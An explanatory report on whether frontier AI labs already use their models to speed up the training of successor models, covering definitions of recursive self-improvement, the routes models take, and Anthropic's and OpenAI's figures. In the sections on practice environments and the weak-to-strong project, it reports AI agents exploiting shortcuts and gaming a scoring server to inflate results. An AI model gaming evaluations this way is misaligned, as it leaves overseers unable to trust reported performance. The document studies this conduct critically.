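# Are frontier AI labs already using models to improve their own training, and what evidence would show it?

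## What is being claimed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a machine better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, as each machine designed a better one and human intelligence fell far behind.

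For decades, recursive self-improvement (RSI) was mostly a subject for theorists. In 2026, people began making claims about it at particular companies, mainly Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models). Both are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Many people say these labs already use their current models to improve the next ones. Some add that US labs' reported lead of six to twelve months over Chinese labs shows they do.

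Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* says the feedback loop is "already running at Anthropic", because code written by Claude goes into the systems that train and test later models. It concedes that no AI system can yet build its successor without significant human involvement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) is more tentative, saying that recursive self-improvement "may already be underway". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, assumes that the big US labs have begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering.

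The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng makes the argument from the lead cautiously. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?"), Qi (祁, 2026) asks why Chinese labs, which had come within months of the US frontier, seem to have dropped back in the second half of 2026. Part of the answer is tighter US limits on advanced chips. Another part is that US labs now obstruct distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Qi suspects that the US lead also comes from the leading labs using their best models for in-house research, and cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have lately improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. Qi does not treat the lead as proof, and says the evidence for a lasting difference in research speed is still insufficient.

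Few people dispute that Chinese models trail. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks of general capability. It is much less clear what the gap shows about self-improvement, partly because Chinese labs also want to achieve it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) "a very plain idea".

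Some doubters think the labs exaggerate. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says Anthropic's figures on AI-written code point to a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote of a "hype train". Others question the companies' motives. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who says the labs' talk of a slowdown looks like "pre-IPO marketing". It also reports an accusation by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that Anthropic spreads fear to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Both companies had just filed for stock-market listings, so the suspicion is reasonable. It is a good reason to want outside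 checks on their numbers, but it doesn't settle whether models are doing the work the labs describe.

### How labs make a frontier model

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up a very large network. An automatic procedure changes them a little at a time, over an enormous number of steps, until the network performs well. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes such systems as grown rather than designed, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

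The first stage is pretraining. The network repeatedly predicts what comes next in a huge body of text and code, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. Before the run, people have to collect and filter the data and choose the network's structure and the training settings ("hyperparameters"). A model could write the filtering software, produce additional training text or search for better settings.

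The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a software bug, and a program or another model scores the results. Training then makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. For agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, Qi describes repeated attempts in real or simulated software environments, which use a growing amount of computing power. Existing models can help build these environments and scoring rules. They can also supply worked examples of finding a problem, testing a fix and recovering from a failure.

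During both stages, staff test the model for ability and for dangerous or dishonest behavior, and they use the results to decide what to change and whether to release it. Models can write test questions, grade answers and search transcripts for problems.

Each stage rests on a much larger body of code and experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a researcher usually designs an improvement, writes an evaluation to measure it, builds the infrastructure to try it at scale, catches the bugs and merges it into a main training run if it works. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI sorts this work into six phases proposed by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Together they make up AI research and development (AI R and D), and much of the work is unglamorous. An Economist article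 republished by Mint mentions connecting layers of bought-in infrastructure, debugging hardware and adjusting hyperparameters, which AI can largely do today with little supervision. The same is not true of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

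### Four versions of the claim

The claim that labs "already" run self-improvement loops has at least four versions, because models could do a little of this work or all of it, and in either case better models could arrive slowly or quickly.

The weakest claim, assistance, is that models do part of the work of building their successors, under human direction. A single good example makes it true, and OpenAI has supplied one. In a statement quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the company said its team had used early versions of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions.

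Acceleration is the further claim that capabilities rise faster because of the models' work than they would without it. Suppose a lab used to need twelve months for a certain step in capability and now needs eight. The claim is true if AI help, and not only new chips and staff, accounts for some of the four months saved. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same lab, in the same year, without its models. OpenAI has nevertheless written a test of speed into its safety rules. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes one of the company's "Critical" thresholds, which is a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A lab could fall far short of this threshold even if its models were speeding up its progress.

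Compounding means that each new model raises the speed at which the next one is made. If equal steps in capability take twelve months, then eight, then eight again, the lab has sped up once and kept that pace. If they take twelve, eight, six and then five months because the models are better, the gains compound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such a self-accelerating cycle in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

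The strongest version of the claim is autonomy, in which a model designs and builds its successor without human involvement. This would be true if a lab gave a model a stock of chips and the model produced a more capable frontier model without any employee choosing the data, the design or the experiments. Mint reports that no model can do this today. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that one will be able to by the end of 2028.

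A lab can meet one version of the claim but not the next. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, found a better way to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This is clearly assistance, but it is very little acceleration. In a lab where experiments wait weeks for available chips, models might write all the code without getting the next model finished any sooner.

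Progress can also accelerate without compounding. The Hyperdimensional essay starts from Amodei's figure of roughly 400% a year for efficiency gains by human researchers, and supposes that automated researchers raise it to 480% or 800%. Either would be a real speed-up, but neither implies that the rate would keep rising. In the essay's most pessimistic case, automated researchers only find sooner what people would have found anyway.

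Efficiency gains can compound even if AI systems do not run the research autonomously. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a future in which gains compound while people continue to set research directions and judge results. It distinguishes this from a future in which AI systems build their own successors, and thinks it is probably heading into the one where people stay in charge of directions and results.

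Autonomy on a small task is also easy to mistake for the ability to build a successor model alone. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, then independent and now at Anthropic, let an agent named Autoresearch speed up the training of a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Within a week the agent had cut the training time from just over two hours to one hour and 39 minutes. Mint quotes Karpathy as saying he "didn't touch anything", but he had chosen the goal and built the starting point, and the resulting chatbot was far weaker than the agent's own underlying model. Even a model that built its successor alone might take longer than human staff using AI tools, in which case its autonomy would not speed up AI development.

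### What the companies mean by RSI

The companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay found that some labs apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that pursues such improvement fully autonomously (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times, September 2026).

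In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used different definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI). On June 2, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described RSI as "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI" and reported "early signs" of it in today's systems. Two days later, Anthropic defined it as an AI system's fully autonomous design and development of its own successor, and wrote, "We are not there yet." Because the definitions differ, both statements could be true of the same lab at the same time, so they don't show that OpenAI was ahead.

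OpenAI's own use of the term "RSI" also varies. In its September posts, it refers to progress toward RSI, to "aligned RSI" and to "full RSI", and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". Its forecasts vary too. In June, Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI expected RSI with little human involvement by March 2028, but in September OpenAI gave the same date for an automated researcher working under human supervision. Elon Musk said in March that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seems to be OpenAI's "new AGI", a reference to artificial general intelligence, an older goal that is just as loosely defined.

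There is little dispute about the loosest version of the claim, that models help build their successors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that people have "for years" used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The amount of help may be new. Anthropic now says that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. The serious disagreement is about whether this help has sped up progress, and even a much higher share would not settle that.

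### Measuring capability

Testing whether progress is accelerating or compounding requires a scale on which progress in 2024 can be compared with progress in 2026. Single benchmarks (standard tests for models) are poor scales because models soon reach the top of them. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. After that, the test can't measure further progress.

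The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It rests on a simple statistical model:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates C, D and a together from a large table of results. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch can compare the C values of an old model and a new one that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The index measures, in points, how well models do on benchmarks, not how useful they are to a research team. If the index starts rising faster, we cannot tell why from the index alone.

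The public record also lags behind events inside a lab. Internal models, which a lab uses itself but has not released, may be the ones used to help build the next generation. Anthropic's charts of its engineers' output, for example, mark the date when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date. Outsiders who date a model by its release will place its effect on research too late. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

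## How a model can take part in training its successor

An existing model can help make the next one in six main ways. It can produce or filter training data, grade answers during reinforcement learning, build practice tasks, speed up the code that runs on the chips, debug training runs, and design and run experiments. The labs have documented some of these uses far better than others, and the amount people still decide varies widely between them.

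### Producing and filtering training data

An older model can write training text for a new one, such as worked solutions to math problems or questions and answers based on a textbook chapter. It can also filter existing text. A lab's raw collection of web text is far too big for people to read, so a model scores the documents and software discards those with low scores. People still decide what kinds of data the new model needs, what instructions the older one gets and how much machine-written ("synthetic") text to include.

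Meta described a clear case of filtering in April 2024. It had found that Llama 2 was good at recognizing high-quality text, so it used Llama 2 to generate training data for the filters that helped select Llama 3's training text. Meta did this about two years before the claims about Anthropic and OpenAI became common.

In SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Distillation of another company's model works much the same way.

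A new model that trains on an older model's answers can pick up their mistakes. Labs can reduce this problem when they can check the answers. For a programming problem, the older model can write many solutions and software can keep only those that pass the tests. The remaining solutions are better than the older model's average work, so the new model can learn to do better than the older one usually does. Essays and research plans have no such test. Frontier labs disclose little about how much of their training text comes from models, so outsiders can't say how much such text contributes to new models.

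### Grading answers

In reinforcement learning, an ordinary program can grade answers to math problems with known solutions, but it can't check whether advice is helpful or a refusal is reasonable. For those judgments, labs at first paid people to compare pairs of answers. They then trained a second model to predict people's choices and used its predictions as grades.

In 2022, Anthropic used a model for part of this work, in a method it called Constitutional AI. The model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers against a short list of written principles, and revised the answers. Anthropic then trained it on the revised versions. In the next stage, which researchers call "reinforcement learning from AI feedback," a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Anthropic used its choices to train the grader for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles and still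 supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

This process produces judgments about which answers are better, and training adjusts the next model's weights to reflect them. Under the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), Anthropic was therefore already practicing it in 2022.

It is less clear how far a model can improve when its grader is weaker than it is, which is the usual situation if an older model grades a newer one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem, which researchers call weak-to-strong supervision. A weak "teacher" model labels the training examples, and a stronger "student" model learns from the labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

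gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap. In the tests, most of the existing methods recovered only about a fifth. Both models were small (half a billion and four billion parameters), so the result may not carry over to a frontier lab, but it suggests that a stronger model can learn much less from a weak teacher than it would from correct labels.

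### Building practice tasks and environments

A typical practice environment for an agent might contain a software project with a bug and hidden tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. Training requires many such environments. An existing model can write the project, plant the bug, write the tests and confirm that a solution exists. The next model then practices there, and the tests determine whether it succeeds. People choose which skills to train and must make sure that a high score reflects the skill.

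That last job is difficult. For the weak-to-strong experiments, Wen and colleagues built tasks in which a model had to judge whether math answers and computer programs were correct. They worked hard to remove shortcuts, for example by balancing right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty wouldn't indicate correctness. The AI agents that took part found shortcuts anyway. One noticed that the most frequent answer to a math problem was usually right. Others ran the programs instead of judging them, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was wrong. The team had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. If a training environment had the same loopholes, reinforcement learning would reward the tricks and the next model would learn them.

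OpenAI's staff give agents the work of building environments for training and evaluation, without much success so far. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved this work, according to the company's November 2026 figures. The figure doesn't show how many environments built by models were used to train a released model, and this route still has the least public evidence.

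### Speeding up the code that runs on chips

Training a frontier model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, on thousands of chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on a chip. A faster kernel gives the same results in less time, so the lab can finish a training run sooner or train for longer on the same budget. It doesn't change what the next model learns from a given run.

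The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It pairs language models with automatic scoring (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini Flash, a fast model, proposes a wide range of changes to a program, and the more powerful Gemini Pro adds deeper suggestions. Evaluation software runs, verifies and scores each new program. The programs go into a database, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which ones to include in the next round of prompts. People choose the problem and decide how to score the solutions.

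One of the kernels used to train Gemini splits a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split it. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Those two numbers are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, because running 1.23 times as fast cuts its time by about 19%, and 19% of a twentieth is about 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would then have cut training time by only about 5%.

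This was a feedback loop, because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve. It saved proportionally more staff time than training time. Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. The company also reported a speedup of up to 32.5% for one version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, but gave no figure for the effect on any training run.

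A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described much wider use. The company now regularly uses the system to help design its next generation of AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing cache memory, which had taken people months in an earlier effort. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna probably gained much more than Google because its code had more room for improvement, since Google's engineers had presumably already tuned Gemini's kernels heavily. Google DeepMind listed synthetic data generation among the system's uses but gave no details. It also published no newer figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to customers, has kept citing the original 1%.

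Models can also improve the chips themselves. In early 2025, OpenAI began using a small model, o3-mini, to help design Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running models. Its team estimates that changes the models proposed shrank the circuitry by about 13% in one main computing unit and 10% in another. In a separate project with AMD, OpenAI's model improved parts of AMD's flagship graphics chip by up to 14% on combined measures of power, speed and size. These gains take a long time to reach a training run because they have to wait until the chips are manufactured and installed.

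With each release, Anthropic tests how well the new model can speed up training code. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. According to Data Science Dojo, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, made the code 69.61 times as fast on what appears to be the same test.

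The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better guide to what to expect from one improvement to code that experts have already tuned. The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all do the same task, and the rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is very large. The comparison with people is weaker because it covers a day's work at most, and Anthropic gives no figure for what a researcher could achieve in a month.

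### Debugging training runs

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. During that time, chips fail, software updates break things, and the model's error can suddenly jump for no obvious reason. Expensive hardware may sit idle while people look for the cause. A model with access to the logs can watch the run, trace a fault and suggest a repair, so the next model's training has fewer interruptions and fewer hidden bugs. People decide whether to accept a risky fix, restart from an earlier point or abandon the run.

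OpenAI based its best-known claim about self-improvement on this kind of work. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself." According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the research team used Codex, for example, to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns as it progressed. Codex also analyzed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes and built applications that showed researchers how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones.

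Other examples on OpenAI's list have little to do with training. Engineers used Codex to find bugs in the software around the model and to work out why a cache was performing badly. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell. To help a researcher find out how much more work it was getting done per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching programs to count things like clarifying questions and positive replies, and ran them over all the session logs.

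"Creating itself" is therefore a generous description, since the announcement contains no evidence that the model did more than assist. OpenAI does not credit the model with a new architecture, a new training method or a dataset. It says the work produced a "powerful acceleration" of its teams, but the announcement gives no measurement of the time saved. The announcement also uses the name Codex for both the product and the model, so readers can't always tell which jobs an early GPT-5.3-Codex did and which an older model did.

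More recent figures suggest that models have become good at part of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them. Monitoring probably suits a model because much of it is reading logs, while launching a run requires the agent to get many settings right at once. OpenAI had already said in September that attendance had fallen at many of the office hours its teams held to help researchers with broken experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them.

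Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a few lines of text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it shows that a model can do this work but not that the result is typical.

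The Chinese lab MiniMax reported a similar use in March 2026. It said an agent running on its M2.7 model handled 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The agent debugged code, tracked experiments, analyzed results and searched the literature, while researchers stepped in for critical decisions.

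### Designing and running experiments

Labs improve their training methods by running experiments, usually on small models first. An AI system can take part in every step, from proposing ideas to analyzing results. It contributes findings, such as a better setting, a change to the network or a new way to use data. People usually choose the question and the measure of success, and they decide which findings to adopt.

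Karpathy's Autoresearch agent, for example, shortened the training of his small chatbot with changes that he did not find very novel. According to Mint, the agent chose better starting values for the training run and widened the span of text that the model could attend to at once. Karpathy, an unusually good researcher, had missed these changes despite spending months on the same code. The agent's advantage seems to have been that it could test a large number of ordinary ideas, which a person would find tedious.

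MiniMax also reported that M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds analyzing failures on coding tasks, changing the code, testing the result and deciding whether to keep the change. The company measured a 30% improvement on its internal tests. The Decoder's account doesn't specify what the agent was changing, so the gain may have come from better software around the model rather than from an improvement in the model itself.

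#### The weak-to-strong project

In a much more ambitious test, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues asked whether AI agents could invent better methods for weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The best result they got recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and the best possible version of the strong one.

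They then set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work. Each had its own isolated computer and the researchers' code for the existing methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, copy one another's programs and send predictions to a server that returned a score. They proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, trained models and analyzed the results without any set procedure. In five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97% of the gap. The work cost about $18,000.

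Some of the agents' methods selected training data or corrected its labels. One scored each example by how well the teacher's label fitted the student's internal representations of similar examples, then kept only the higher-scoring half, which recovered 75% of the gap. Another estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example and corrected the labels accordingly, which recovered 78%.

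The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. The researchers spent a week adjusting known methods, while the agents had 800 hours, were free to invent new methods and could start from the researchers' code. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which allowed some of them to cheat, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but unlimited scoring still makes it easier to find a method that happens to suit one test.

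For that reason, the results of applying the agents' methods to other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on math tasks and 47% on coding tasks. The coding result was still twice that of the researchers' methods. The second-best method recovered 75% on math but made performance worse on coding.

Then the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 78% of the gap and that another had recovered 93%. The team tried only one idea, with a simple way of scoring, so the failure doesn't prove that the others would also fail. Still, the project gave Anthropic no demonstrated improvement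 to a production model.

Besides choosing the topic, people selected the models and the data, and they picked a problem with a single numerical measure of success, which Anthropic says makes the problem unusually suitable for automation. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still did almost three times as well as the researchers. Too much guidance also hurt performance, as agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could first run a small experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

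#### Choosing the next step

Most research has no automatic score, so researchers have to judge what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make this judgment, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

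Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than the company's own staff. A chess program compared with a grandmaster only on the grandmaster's blunders would look strong even if it were the weaker player, because any sensible move would beat a blunder.

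Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The overall win rate therefore depends heavily on which moments are selected. By a rough calculation, a model that wins 64% of the time when the researcher errs and 20% of the time when the researcher chooses well would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers erred in more than about two-thirds of their decisions. Anthropic's staff presumably err less often than that.

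Comparing the models with each other is more reasonable, since they were tested on the same 129 moments. The improvement from 51% to 64% is probably real, though with so few cases, chance alone could easily shift either figure by about four points. The judge was a Claude model and may favor suggestions that resemble its own. The low score on the strong moments is some reassurance, because a judge that simply favored Claude's suggestions would have favored them there too. Anthropic's description of the result as an "early signal" that models are improving at such decisions seems about right.

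#### Who had the ideas

OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarizes the answers. The researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with every idea they considered central, though models had helped implement those ideas.

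Two months later, pretraining researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

This evidence depends on people's memories and on what each person counts as a central idea, and a shift between two models could easily be due to chance. But it agrees with OpenAI's records of how its staff use agents. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and staff mostly used them to carry out research that people had planned.

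### Which routes reach the weights

An older model can directly influence its successor's weights by producing training data, grades and practice environments. It usually produces so much of this material that people can check only a sample, so it can pass on its skills and errors without any researcher noticing.

When a model debugs code or runs experiments, it mostly saves staff time. Its repairs, results and suggestions change the next model only if they go into a training run, and people at the labs still make that decision for the most important changes. But the effect can be large, because a better training method can improve everything the next model learns, whereas a batch of synthetic math problems may improve only its math.

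Faster kernels mainly save chip time, so they don't fit either description. They also save some staff time, as the AlphaEvolve case shows, but they add nothing to what the next model learns unless the lab uses the saved computing power for more training or experiments.

A few researchers have recently let a model edit weights directly instead of using training. The Rio Times describes a November 2026 blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a set of 500 math problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every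 session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one.

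## How much of the development work models do

A lab could have a few striking examples of models helping to build their successors and still do nearly all the work without them. To find out how common the help is, the lab has to measure the share of its development work that models do. That share depends heavily on the unit of work. Suppose that in one week a team finishes nine one-hour bug fixes and one experimental design that takes 31 hours. If a model does all the bug fixes, it has done 90% of the tasks but less than a quarter of the hours.

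Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026. Anthropic estimated what share of its work Claude does, while OpenAI mostly measured how much its staff use agents and how often the agents succeed.

### Lines of code

Code is the easiest part of the work to count. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the shared version of the company's software. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

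Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Their estimate is compatible with the 80% figure because it includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged for production. The 80% is probably a little low even for production code. Anthropic's tracking software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that no person typed, such as files generated by ordinary programs.

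The total amount of code has also grown. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude started working alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere in the article, Anthropic compares current output with the whole period from 2021 to 2025. That baseline should be slightly higher because output was already rising in 2025, so the eightfold figure is best read as approximate.

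If output per engineer has risen eightfold, about seven of every eight lines merged today are extra code that the same engineer would not have merged in 2024. Only a small part of Claude's 80% can therefore be code that people would otherwise have typed. How much the extra code matters for the next model depends on what it is for.

Models do some development work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service that lets other companies' software use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on this. The fixes help customers and raise Claude's share of the code, but they didn't free four years of anyone's time for research.

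Anthropic similarly says that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the total.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code finishes a job without correction. The success rate on the most open-ended jobs reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of jobs that staff attempt changes over time.

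Code output has also surged outside AI labs. Anthropic notes that programmers recorded about a billion changes on GitHub, the main platform for sharing software, in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, which is about 14 times the earlier rate. These figures count changes rather than lines of code, and some of the growth must come from new users. But most GitHub users are not building frontier models, so a large rise in code is weak evidence of self-improvement unless the code goes into training a model.

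### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Researchers also do much besides writing code, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. To assess models' part in this wider range of work, Anthropic had relied partly on surveying its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommended surveying more people, offering finer-grained answer options and reporting other kinds of evidence.

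In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve, and economists use it to study automation. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to help much with studying frontier labs, so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and development. It sorted them into the six phases that OpenAI also uses, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. The last column below illustrates them with the task of monitoring a training run.

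| Level | Name | What the AI does | Watching over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up, without changing how people do the work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | The AI writes a program that plots the new model's errors |
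| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | The AI tests each possible cause of a fault that the engineer suggests |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The AI finds the cause and prepares a repair, and the engineer approves it |
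| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The AI repairs and restarts the run by itself |

Anthropic placed its own work on this scale by examining internal records, including workplace chat messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A model seems to have done at least some of the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges limitations, including the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

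By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at the "collaborates" level or above, so about two-thirds was at "collaborates" itself and less than a tenth was at "assists" or below. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

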